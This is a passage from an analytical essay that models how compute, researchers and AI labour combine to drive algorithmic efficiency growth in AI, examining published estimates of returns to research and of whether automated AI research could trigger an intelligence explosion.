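The proof for two inputs carries over, so the cost shares can again serve as the weights. In their own calculation, they assume that staff and experiment compute both grow 3× a year and that the third term is still small. Because the two growth rates are equal, their average is the same whatever the shares. Effort then grows at ln 3, or 1.10, close to the 1.15 from OpenAI's figures.

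The third term may not stay small. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research compute triples each year, the compute used for this assistance grew about 173-fold in those six months. No laboratory publishes what share of its spending goes to this compute, but an example shows how much that share matters.

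Suppose coding assistance reached 5% of research spending at the end of the six months. With steady exponential growth, it would have started at about 0.05% and stayed below 1% for nearly the first four months. Summing its daily contributions, each weighted by that day's share, gives only about 6% more effort by the end. By then, though, a 5% share of an input still growing at that pace would add 0.5 a year to $g_F$, nearly half as much as people and experiments contribute together. An input with a tiny share can grow very fast without much effect and then begin to matter within months, so the two-input formula is safer to use with data from before 2025.

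The growth of effort can also be calculated by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending, which avoids weighting quantities by shares. Suppose spending triples each year, a log growth rate of 1.10. Two thirds goes to compute, whose price per operation falls by 30% a year, and the rest goes to wages, which rise by 10%. The average input price then falls at a rate of about 0.2, so effort grows at about 1.3. This method needs a price index that covers both compute, which gets cheaper quickly, and wages, which do not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no such index and suggest that laboratories publish one along with their total research spending.

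### How easily compute replaces people

A single compute weight is appropriate only if the weight stays constant as compute becomes more plentiful, which depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. For a firm that minimises costs, σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers.

At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case with fixed weights, the firm buys just enough extra compute to keep the spending shares unchanged. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and the firm spends a larger share of its budget on compute as it gets cheaper. For example, more computation can replace careful experimental design. If σ is below 1, the two are complements. At the extreme, σ = 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so extra chips are useless without extra people.

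A common formula for all these cases, known as constant elasticity of substitution, is

$$F = \left[\gamma K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\gamma)L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where γ sets the relative importance of the inputs. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that effort still grows at a weighted average of the two input growth rates, but the weight on compute, ε, now depends on how much compute there is per researcher:

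$$g_F = \varepsilon g_K + (1-\varepsilon)g_L, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

At OpenAI, compute per employee grows at 1.3 − 0.85 = 0.45 a year. If σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the right-hand side keeps rising, ε approaches 1, and effort eventually grows at the rate of the faster input. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so ε approaches 0 and effort eventually grows at the rate of the slower input, because growth in the faster input makes less and less difference.

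How long "eventually" takes depends on σ. The table starts each case with ε = 0.67 and keeps the input growth rates fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort growth at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 1 (fixed weights) | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.30 |

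With σ at 0.1, nearly all of the fall would come in the first year. For moderate values of σ, a field takes about a decade to approach its long-run rate, and few people would expect OpenAI's inputs to keep growing at their current pace for that long. Fixed weights are therefore a decent approximation over a few years unless compute and researchers are very strong complements.

### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

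*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is an attempt to measure σ at the companies themselves. The pair gathered 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If firms minimise costs, the formula above implies

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

so σ is the slope of a line that relates compute per employee to the wage relative to the price of compute. The constant can differ between laboratories, which allows for permanent differences between them.

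Assembling the data took a good deal of guesswork. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, the pair used the rental rates of the chips that each laboratory probably had at the time. They assumed that each laboratory's research compute equalled a third of its training compute in every year, based on the press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

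Their main estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over the decade, and laboratories increased their compute per employee by an even larger percentage. If this estimate is right, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

But researchers may have to test a new training method on models close to the size of the largest current ones, because results from small models don't always carry over. The pair therefore repeated the estimate with the variant of their model that counts near-frontier experiments (research compute divided by training compute). Using the same data, they got a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that people and experiments are nearly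 perfect complements.

The reversal occurs because an operation has become cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-scale experiment has become more expensive. Training runs have grown faster than prices have fallen. In both versions, laboratories spend a growing share of their research budget on compute, which suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes if the price of the compute input is falling and complements if it is rising.

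Several variations test how far these results depend on the data.

| Sample or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wage levels to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

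The second column looks steadier than the first, but its data are worse. Research compute is always a third of training compute in these data, so the number of frontier experiments, one of the two inputs, is the same for every laboratory in every year. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but such a close fit is unsurprising under these conditions and is little evidence of how research works.

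The estimates that count raw compute avoid this problem, but they are less robust than they appear from the headline figure. Pricing compute differently lowers σ to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, too large to exclude a value of 1. The estimates of σ may also be too high, because the regression attributes the growth in compute to falling chip prices. Laboratories expanded their compute over this decade largely because they found that bigger models worked better, and they might have done so even if chips had not become cheaper over the same years.

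One argument for the version with frontier experiments is that adding training compute to the regression changes the estimate of σ enormously, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure. This shows that the simple version is probably wrong, but not that the alternative is right, because adding a variable to a misspecified regression can make the estimate worse. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. They propose randomly assigning different amounts of staff and compute to research teams or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

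### Effort growth under each rule

OpenAI's growth rates can be combined under each of these assumptions. If only frontier-scale experiments count and their number stays constant, the calculation uses zero in place of the growth rate of compute.

| How compute and labour combine | Effort growth if all experiment compute counts | Effort growth if only a constant number of frontier experiments counts |
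|---|---|---|
| Complements, long run | 0.85 (2.3× a year) | 0 |
| Fixed weights, ε = 0.67 | 1.15 (3.2× a year) | 0.28 (1.3× a year) |
| Substitutes, long run | 1.30 (3.7× a year) | 0.85 (2.3× a year) |

If all experiment compute counts, the rule for combining inputs makes only a modest difference. The highest figure in that column is about 1.5 times the lowest, because OpenAI's compute and staff have grown at fairly similar rates. Counting frontier experiments instead of operations makes a much larger difference. With fixed weights, it cuts the growth of effort by a factor of four, so any given rate of efficiency growth implies returns to research that are four times as high.

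The second column is an extreme case because it assumes researchers never get better at learning from small experiments. Suppose each year they could get the same information from experiments half the size, relative to the largest models. The effective number of experiments would double each year, and, with fixed weights, effort would grow at 0.74 instead of 0.28. Laboratories routinely extrapolate from small models to large ones, but the data on their compute and staff don't show how quickly they are getting better at it.

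## How soon growth settles, and when no steady rate exists

Efficiency growth in the wider economy probably takes decades to reach its steady rate. If it took that long in AI, the steady rate would be a poor guide to AI progress. But at OpenAI, where research effort roughly triples each year, the same equation implies that growth settles in months, as long as people supply the research labour. If AI systems supply it, growth may settle at a much higher rate or never settle.

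### The speed of convergence

The derivation of the steady rate included an equation for how quickly growth itself changes. With x standing for the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, it becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(\lambda g_F - \beta x)$$

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that multiplies while it is small and levels off as it fills its habitat. Here x levels off at λg_F/β, the steady rate. The easiest way to find out how fast is to follow 1/x, which obeys a simpler equation:

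$$\frac{d(1/x)}{dt} = \beta - \lambda g_F\,\frac{1}{x}$$

The gap between 1/x and its final value shrinks exponentially at the rate λg_F. Efficiency's doubling time is 0.693/x, so it behaves in the same way:

$$T_A(t) = T^{*} + (T_0 - T^{*})\,e^{-\lambda g_F t}$$

where T₀ is the doubling time at the start and T* the one on the steady path. The gap halves every 0.693/(λg_F) years. The growth rate x closes its own gap with about the same half-life once it is near the steady rate.

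With OpenAI's effort growth of 1.15 a year, the gap between the current and steady-state doubling times has a half-life of about 7 months if λ = 1 and 14 months if λ = 0.5. Suppose λ = 1 and efficiency is doubling every four months, but the inputs can sustain a doubling only every eight months. The doubling time rises to six months after 7 months and to seven months after 14 months.

The half-life does not depend on the difficulty exponent β. A higher β makes each discovery add more to the difficulty of the next, but it also lowers the steady rate, so fewer discoveries accumulate. These effects cancel near the steady path.

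American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4% a year. At that pace the half-life is 17 years if λ = 1 and 35 years if λ = 0.5, so growth economists can't assume the post-war decades were close to a steady path. For the chess program Stockfish, a fitted λ of 0.39 and effort growth of 23% a year give a half-life of nearly eight years, which helps explain why dividing its two growth rates gave such a bad estimate of r.

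Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life for AI "on the order of months" and therefore leave the transition out of their forecasts. That seems reasonable unless λ is very small. At λ = 0.1, the half-life would be six years even at OpenAI's pace. The equation also assumes no delay between new compute and discoveries, or between discoveries and better models, but in practice installing chips and training models takes time.

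### What a slowdown would reveal

Suppose the growth rate of OpenAI's compute halves from 1.3 to 0.65 a year while its staff keep growing at 0.85. With a compute weight of 0.67, effort growth falls from 1.15 to 0.72. If r is 0.955, the value that fits OpenAI's inputs when efficiency triples each year, the steady rate falls from about 3× to about 2× a year. The half-life of the transition also lengthens, to 12 months if λ = 1, because effort grows more slowly.

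| Time after the slowdown | Efficiency growth if λ = 1 | Efficiency growth if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 3.0× a year | 3.0× a year |
| 1 year | 2.3× | 2.5× |
| 2 years | 2.1× | 2.3× |
| 3 years | 2.0× | 2.2× |
| Long run | 2.0× | 2.0× |

With λ = 1, efficiency rises about 12-fold over the first three years. It would have risen 27-fold without the slowdown, and only 8-fold if growth had dropped to its new steady rate immediately.

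The two columns start and end at the same values because steady growth depends only on the ratio λ/β, but the path between those values depends on λ itself. When the slowdown begins, βx still equals the old value of λg_F, so the proportional rate at which x changes is λ times the change in effort growth. Effort growth has fallen by 0.44, so efficiency growth starts to fall at a rate of 44% a year if λ = 1 and 22% if λ = 0.5. Dividing a measurement of that initial rate by 0.44 would give λ.

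The columns are never far apart, and existing measurements are much too imprecise to distinguish 2.3× from 2.5×. Whitfill and colleagues infer a rate of 3.5× a year from time horizons, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2× to 37×. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, had only an average growth rate, not a yearly series. They note that earlier estimates of λ were above 1, which they find unrealistic, but they hope the ratio is more reliable than either exponent.

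A sudden jump in effort would be a better test than a slowdown, because the pace of progress would change immediately, by an amount that depends only on λ and the size of the jump.

### Forecasts of a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues forecast that OpenAI's projected spending will delay a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. Their forecasts apply the steady-rate formula to each year's compute growth and leave out the transition. This overstates the delay a little, because efficiency growth takes a while to fall. In the example above with λ = 1, the lag eventually leaves efficiency 57% higher than an immediate drop would, equal to eight months of progress at the new rate.

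The delay depends much more on when a milestone would have arrived if compute growth had not slowed. AI agents reach a given time horizon at 50% reliability sooner than at 80%, so more of the progress toward the 50% milestone happens before the slowdown. This is why the delay for a one-month horizon is four years at 50% reliability and seven at 80%.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, however large the models become. To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same training methods. Ten times as much compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families reasonably well over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, but the gains seemed to level off at the highest levels.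 If the forecast accounts for this levelling off, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. Their main forecasts may therefore understate the delay, although two model families are weak evidence either way.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only research input, but including researchers changes the result little. When compute growth halves, time-horizon growth falls by 50% under their assumption and by 46% when researchers are included with the corrected weights. They also argue that hiring would probably slow along with chip purchases, because the same investors pay for both. If staff growth also halves, the reduction is the full 50%.

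The assumption fails if AI systems can keep research going without more chips, so the forecasts hold only until that kind of feedback becomes important.

### A steady rate with AI researchers

Suppose AI systems do all the research labour. The amount of labour then depends on how much compute runs them and how much work each operation produces. If that compute grows as fast as experiment compute, and work per operation rises in proportion to A, then

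$$g_L = g_K + g_A$$

Efficiency growth is now on both sides of the steady-rate formula:

$$g_A = r\,[\,\varepsilon g_K + (1-\varepsilon)(g_K + g_A)\,]$$

Collecting the terms in g_A gives

$$g_A = \frac{r\,g_K}{1 - r(1-\varepsilon)}$$

provided that r(1 − ε) is below 1. This product is the strength of the feedback. When efficiency rises by 1%, AI labour rises by 1%, which raises effort by (1 − ε)% and eventually raises efficiency by a further r(1 − ε)%. That increase produces another, smaller one, and so on. If the product is below 1, the series has a finite sum.

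With r = 0.955 and ε = 0.67, the product r(1 − ε) is 0.32 and efficiency grows about 6× a year, compared with 3× when people do the research. Labour now grows at least as fast as compute, which alone would raise the rate to 3.5×, and the feedback accounts for the rest of the increase. The table keeps OpenAI's input growth and varies the returns to research.

| Returns to research, r | Human researchers | AI researchers |
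|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× a year | 2.2× a year |
| 0.955 | 3.0× | 6.1× |
| 1.5 | 5.6× | 48× |
| 2 | 10× | about 2,100× |
| 3.5 | 56× | no steady rate |

The limit is at r = 1/(1 − ε), or about 3. The formula should not be trusted when it gives figures such as 2,100× a year, but they do show how sensitive the result becomes as r approaches the limit.

The transition to the new rate follows from the same kind of equation as before:

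$$\frac{d\ln x}{dt} = \lambda g_K - [\,\beta - \lambda(1-\varepsilon)\,]\,x$$

AI labour partly offsets the growing difficulty of discoveries, so the effective difficulty exponent is the smaller number in square brackets. The half-life is now 0.693/(λg_K), or 6.4 months with λ = 1. In the main example, efficiency growth would rise from 3× a year to 4.7× after one year and 5.6× after two. Below the limit, feedback multiplies growth from outside inputs but can't replace it, so if compute stopped growing, the first term would vanish and progress would fade, though more slowly than with a fixed human staff.

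Above the limit the bracket is negative, so faster progress leads to still faster progress. With r = 3.5, λ = 1 and efficiency initially tripling each year, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity in about two and a half years if compute keeps growing at 1.3. With a fixed stock of chips it takes about 20 years, because the feedback is then only just strong enough to make progress accelerate.

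Efficiency can't become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats a prediction that it will as a marker of where the equation must stop describing reality. One reason it must stop is generation time, the time an improved AI system takes to help produce the next improvement. For efficiency to reach infinity in finite time, generation times would have to shrink rapidly towards zero, but training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch shortens the cycle, though nobody knows by how much.

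At the exact limit between steady growth and reaching infinity at a finite date, the growth rate of efficiency rises exponentially if compute is still growing. Efficiency then eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date.

### What could move the limit

The value of 3 assumes that training efficiency converts one for one into research labour, which need not be true. If a method halves the compute needed to run a model, a laboratory can run twice as many copies. If it halves the compute needed to train one, the laboratory gets a better model instead of more copies, and it is unclear how many extra researchers that is worth. Chan and colleagues call the one-for-one assumption "potentially questionable", but most estimates of r for AI use training efficiency.

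More generally, suppose labour per operation rises as $A^c$. The strength of the feedback is then rc(1 − ε). At c = 0.5, the example's steady rate drops from 6× to 4.4× a year and the limit on r rises to 6. At c = 1.5, the rate is 10.5× a year and the limit on r is 2. A value of c above 1 is plausible if researchers' quality matters more than their number, for example if no number of mediocre researchers can do the work of one exceptional researcher.

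How easily labour replaces experiments matters even more. With AI researchers, labour grows faster than compute, so fixed weights can't be right for long unless the elasticity of substitution is 1. If labour and compute are complements, compute growth eventually limits progress, and efficiency growth settles at rg_K, about 3.5× a year in the example, so a steady rate exists for any r. If they are substitutes, the effective compute weight eventually falls to zero and the limit on r drops to 1, barely above the example's 0.955. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they are substitutes in one specification and complements in the other, which counts near-frontier experiments. In that version, progress would eventually stop if the number of experiments stayed constant, however many AI researchers there were.

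Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. Past efficiency gains did this too, so an estimate of r that counts physical operations already includes the benefit, as a lower measured β. Letting efficiency multiply both inputs would count the benefit twice, and would seem to lower the limit to r = 1 even with fixed weights. AI labour is different because people did nearly all the research in the years behind these estimates.

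Calculations that leave out experiment compute project much faster progress. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume that AI systems do all the research and that compute is not a bottleneck. Under these assumptions, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

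With the same exponents, a fixed stock of compute and a compute weight of 0.67, each doubling would instead take 46% longer than the last. Ho and Whitfill make the same correction to their own estimates by multiplying r by the labour weight, about a third, which brings all their central values below 1. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the omission and warn that existing estimates of r may be too high because they come from years when compute was growing quickly. But most of those estimates leave out gains made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

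### How strong the feedback was in 2026

AI systems were doing a good deal of the research in 2026, though not yet all of it. Chan and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's own count, the share of the company's research and development work that AI did with no more than high-level human oversight rose from 1% in March to 26% by August. This share doesn't directly measure the strength of the feedback, because the automated tasks may be the easy ones, or people may still be doing the steps that hold up everything else.

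Cunningham and colleagues attempt a more direct estimate. They ask when AI progress could accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute, which happens when the feedback strength exceeds 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 (one natural-log unit) adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 does too. With r = 1, the feedback sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

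To estimate the actual increase, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. The gap is 16 points. Studies from around the start of that period found no clear productivity benefit from AI, while Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The feedback strength is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration would require.

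This estimate is rough and probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and the staff who gave it were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. More importantly, a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity raises research effort by less than fourfold, since experiments matter too. With a labour weight of 0.33, effort rises by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per point, which gives a feedback strength of 0.19.

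But an average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If half of the fourfold gain (on a logarithmic scale) came with the last four points, those points were worth 17% each, which is above the threshold before the adjustment for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect per point is rising. Chan and colleagues write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite an earlier version of the same calculation, so their judgement isn't separate evidence.

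Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary spurt. For example, a model's training might have two stages that each use half the compute, with AI systems good at improving only one. Even if they cut that stage's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts like this because AI will probably speed up work that is easy to check, such as making inference faster, before it speeds up the design of new architectures.

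All these calculations treat a more capable AI system as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to accelerate with fixed compute and a fixed human staff. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes extremely abundant, but progress is limited by how quickly people finish the remaining tasks. Improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more and more tasks.

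Each condition requires a ratio to exceed 1. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour, which is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that previously only people could do. After removing the part of the trend that comes from growing compute, he gets capability returns of 3.45.

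| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations in which both conditions hold, with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published estimates. Tadepalli stresses that it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. His model also leaves out experiment compute, which he acknowledges is a critical omission. Adding it with OpenAI's growth rates and giving it a weight of 0.67 lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80, and multiplying by the labour weight gives a feedback strength of only 0.26. Efficiency returns close to 1 therefore indicate imminent acceleration only if AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

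In 80% of the simulations, efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions. The growth rate of efficiency is also the most uncertain input. Tadepalli's preferred figure of 1.17 a year comes from the falling price of getting a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, after subtracting improvements in hardware. Because that figure rests on a few open models over about a year and a half, he pools it with three estimates based on training. The combined estimate is 0.92 a year. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the variance in whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for knowing the other five inputs together.

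## Language models: the measured rates and the returns they imply

Published estimates of how fast language models become more efficient range from 1.6× to 20× a year. Researchers measure different kinds of performance, count different kinds of training, and often have data on only a few models. The implied returns to research, r, therefore vary widely too. Given OpenAI's effort growth of 1.15 a year, r is about 0.95 if efficiency triples each year and about 2 if it grows tenfold.

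### Following the cheapest model

The most direct method is to fix a score and measure how quickly the least training compute any model has used to reach it falls over time. The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b is similar. Epoch AI used the scores of older GPT models to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b on MMLU, and the result implies gains of 2× to 5× a year.

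Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the method at many levels of capability and got much faster rates. At three of these levels, the compute requirement fell by 17× to 26× a year. The median across all levels was 16×, which halves the requirement about every three months. Overall, Scher expected a rate of about 20× for the following year, lower than the title's 60×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

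This method is weak because each line runs through very few points. xAI released Grok 4 about a month before OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that one-month gain over a year gives 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. This figure is implausible and has little effect on a median across many levels, but smaller errors of the same kind are harder to spot.

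Scher's method measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how little compute developers need to match a level that someone has already reached, which may be easier than getting there first. For instance, they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. This apparent 33-fold efficiency gain leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and a laboratory with no larger model to copy couldn't have achieved it. Distillation can't fully explain the fast estimates, though, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast progress.

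Readers of Scher's post objected that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Both would make newer models look more efficient than they are. Readers also objected that newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning training is arguably a better algorithm, as the Transformer was, but a model that reasons at length also uses more compute for every answer, and a comparison of training compute alone leaves out that extra compute.

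### Fitting a model to compute and date

The alternative is to use all the models at once, including those that were never the cheapest at anything. Suppose performance P rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and efficiency grows at a constant rate g. With C as training compute and t as the date,

$$P = k \ln(A\,C) + \text{constant} = k \ln C + k g\, t + \text{constant}$$

Regressing performance on compute and date gives two coefficients, k for compute and kg for date. Dividing kg by k gives g, the growth rate of efficiency.

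The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, published in 2024. It covers about a decade of models and measures performance by loss, a model's average error when predicting the next piece of a text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, usually rounded to 3×. Progress was faster than in other areas of software, though growth in compute contributed more to the improvement of language models. With updated data, the 95% interval for the annual gain runs from 1.5× to 64×.

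For several years, most calculations used that 3× figure. It applies to pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It excludes post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions, use tools or reason. Since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, much of the visible progress has come from post-training, so the 3× is best read as a historical figure.

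*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader measure of capability than loss. It combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale, using the method that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then estimates k, the number of points a model gains on that scale when compute rises 2.7-fold (one natural-log unit). The estimate comes from model families whose members share the same data and training methods, so differences in capability within a family should come only from compute.

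With k known, every model's score splits into a part due to compute and a remainder, b, due to better methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 points a year. The average k was 0.168, so

$$g = \frac{0.297}{0.168} = 1.77$$

or about 6× a year. Only three families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's Llama, and they disagree badly.

| Model family | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
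|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

With a lower k, compute accounts for less of the improvement and better methods account for more. A lower k also shrinks the denominator, so a modest change in k has a large effect on the result. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gives such a low value. They were suspicious of it but had no strong reason to exclude it.

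The most capable model at a given time isn't necessarily the most efficient, since it may simply have used more compute. When Ho and colleagues instead tracked the models with the highest b, the central estimate rose to 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

Chan and colleagues drew on the same paper in September 2026 when they wrote that training efficiency doubles roughly every 4.5 months, which is 6.3× a year. Their figure restates the paper's central estimate of 6×, so it shouldn't count as a new measurement.

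### Working backwards from time horizons

In the model that Whitfill and colleagues built for METR's time horizon, the horizon grows at γ times the growth rate of effective compute. Solving for efficiency growth gives

$$g_A = \frac{g_{\text{horizon}}}{\gamma} - g_C$$

where g_C is the growth rate of training compute. Their comparison of models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families put γ at 0.454, and they took the other two growth rates from the non-Chinese models in METR's data whose training compute Epoch AI has estimated. The result was 1.265 a year, or 3.5×, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×.

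That interval is wide because the efficiency estimate is sensitive to γ. If the time horizon grows at 1.19 a year, effective compute has to grow at 1.19/0.454 = 2.62, of which 1.27 is efficiency and 1.35 is training compute. With the other rates unchanged, efficiency would grow 5× a year if γ were 0.40 and 2.8× if it were 0.50. Two families of open models are too few to determine γ more precisely than that.

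This estimate has an advantage over the 2024 one because time horizons include the benefits of post-training and measure something closer to useful work. It is also close to two other figures that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares with the 2024 estimate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, and a study of open-model prices, adjusted for cheaper hardware, found about 3×. The agreement is encouraging, but the first figure is a guess, and the second reflects the cost of running a model, which can fall without any improvement in training.

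Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 estimate and the combined benchmark scale, reviewed this literature for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess was 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho added that the guess might change from day to day.

| Performance measure | Yearly gain | Growth rate g | Interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
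| Loss | 3× | 1.10 | 1.5–64× (95%) | Excludes post-training |
| METR time horizon | 3.5× | 1.27 | 2–37× (95%) | γ comes from two model families |
| Combined benchmarks, most capable models | 6× | 1.77 | 1–50× (across families) | k comes from three generations of Llama |
| Combined benchmarks, most efficient models | 9× | 2.20 | 3–40× (across families) | Same |
| Cheapest model at each level | 16× | 2.77 | none for the median | Few models per level |
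| Ho's overall judgement | 10× | 2.30 | 2–50× (80%) | Not a measurement |

Better training data raises all of these figures. If laboratories improve their data through research, the gains belong in A, and the researchers who produce them belong in L. If laboratories instead buy more data from outside contractors, as the billions they now spend on it suggest, the gains come from an input that no estimate of research effort includes.

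Post-training is more awkward to account for because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. If a benchmark score reflects post-training but the compute estimate omits it, some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain in general, and consider better estimates the most useful data that companies could release for measuring g.

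### When laboratories differ in quality

The regression on compute and date assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given time. This is clearly false, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that it can bias the result if the quality of a laboratory's methods, which the data don't record, is related to how much compute it uses.

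If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best researchers, their models do better for both reasons, but the regression does not measure researcher quality and attributes the whole advantage to compute. That leaves too little of the improvement over time to attribute to better methods, so the estimate of g is too low. The estimate is too high if the laboratories with the least compute have the best methods, perhaps because scarcity forces them to use compute more efficiently.

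A small example shows how much this matters. Let ρ be the percentage by which efficiency is higher at a laboratory with 1% more compute in the same year. The estimated growth rate is then

$$\hat{g} = \frac{g_A + g_C}{1+\rho} - g_C$$

Suppose the true rate is 3× a year and training compute grows 5× a year. The regression would give 1.7× a year if ρ = 0.25 and 7.4× if ρ = −0.25. A laboratory with ten times its rival's compute would be 1.8 times as efficient as the rival in the first case, and the rival would be 1.8 times as efficient in the second. Differences of that size between companies seem plausible.

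Epoch AI takes the objection seriously and says growth might be as much as nine times slower than its 2024 model implies. If the factor of nine applies to the continuous rate, efficiency would grow by only 13% a year. That rate would be hard to reconcile with the GPT-3 comparison, which does not rely on the same regression.

Estimating the effect of compute within one family of models removes much of this bias, because the members share their methods. The combined benchmark scale and the time-horizon estimate both do this, but their results depend on a few open families, which may not resemble the models at the leading laboratories. I expect the true effect of compute to differ between families, as the three generations of Llama suggest, so neither estimating within families nor estimating across them is clearly better.

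### GPT-2 as a fixed target

Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. This is a longer record at a single level of performance. They give no source for the figure.

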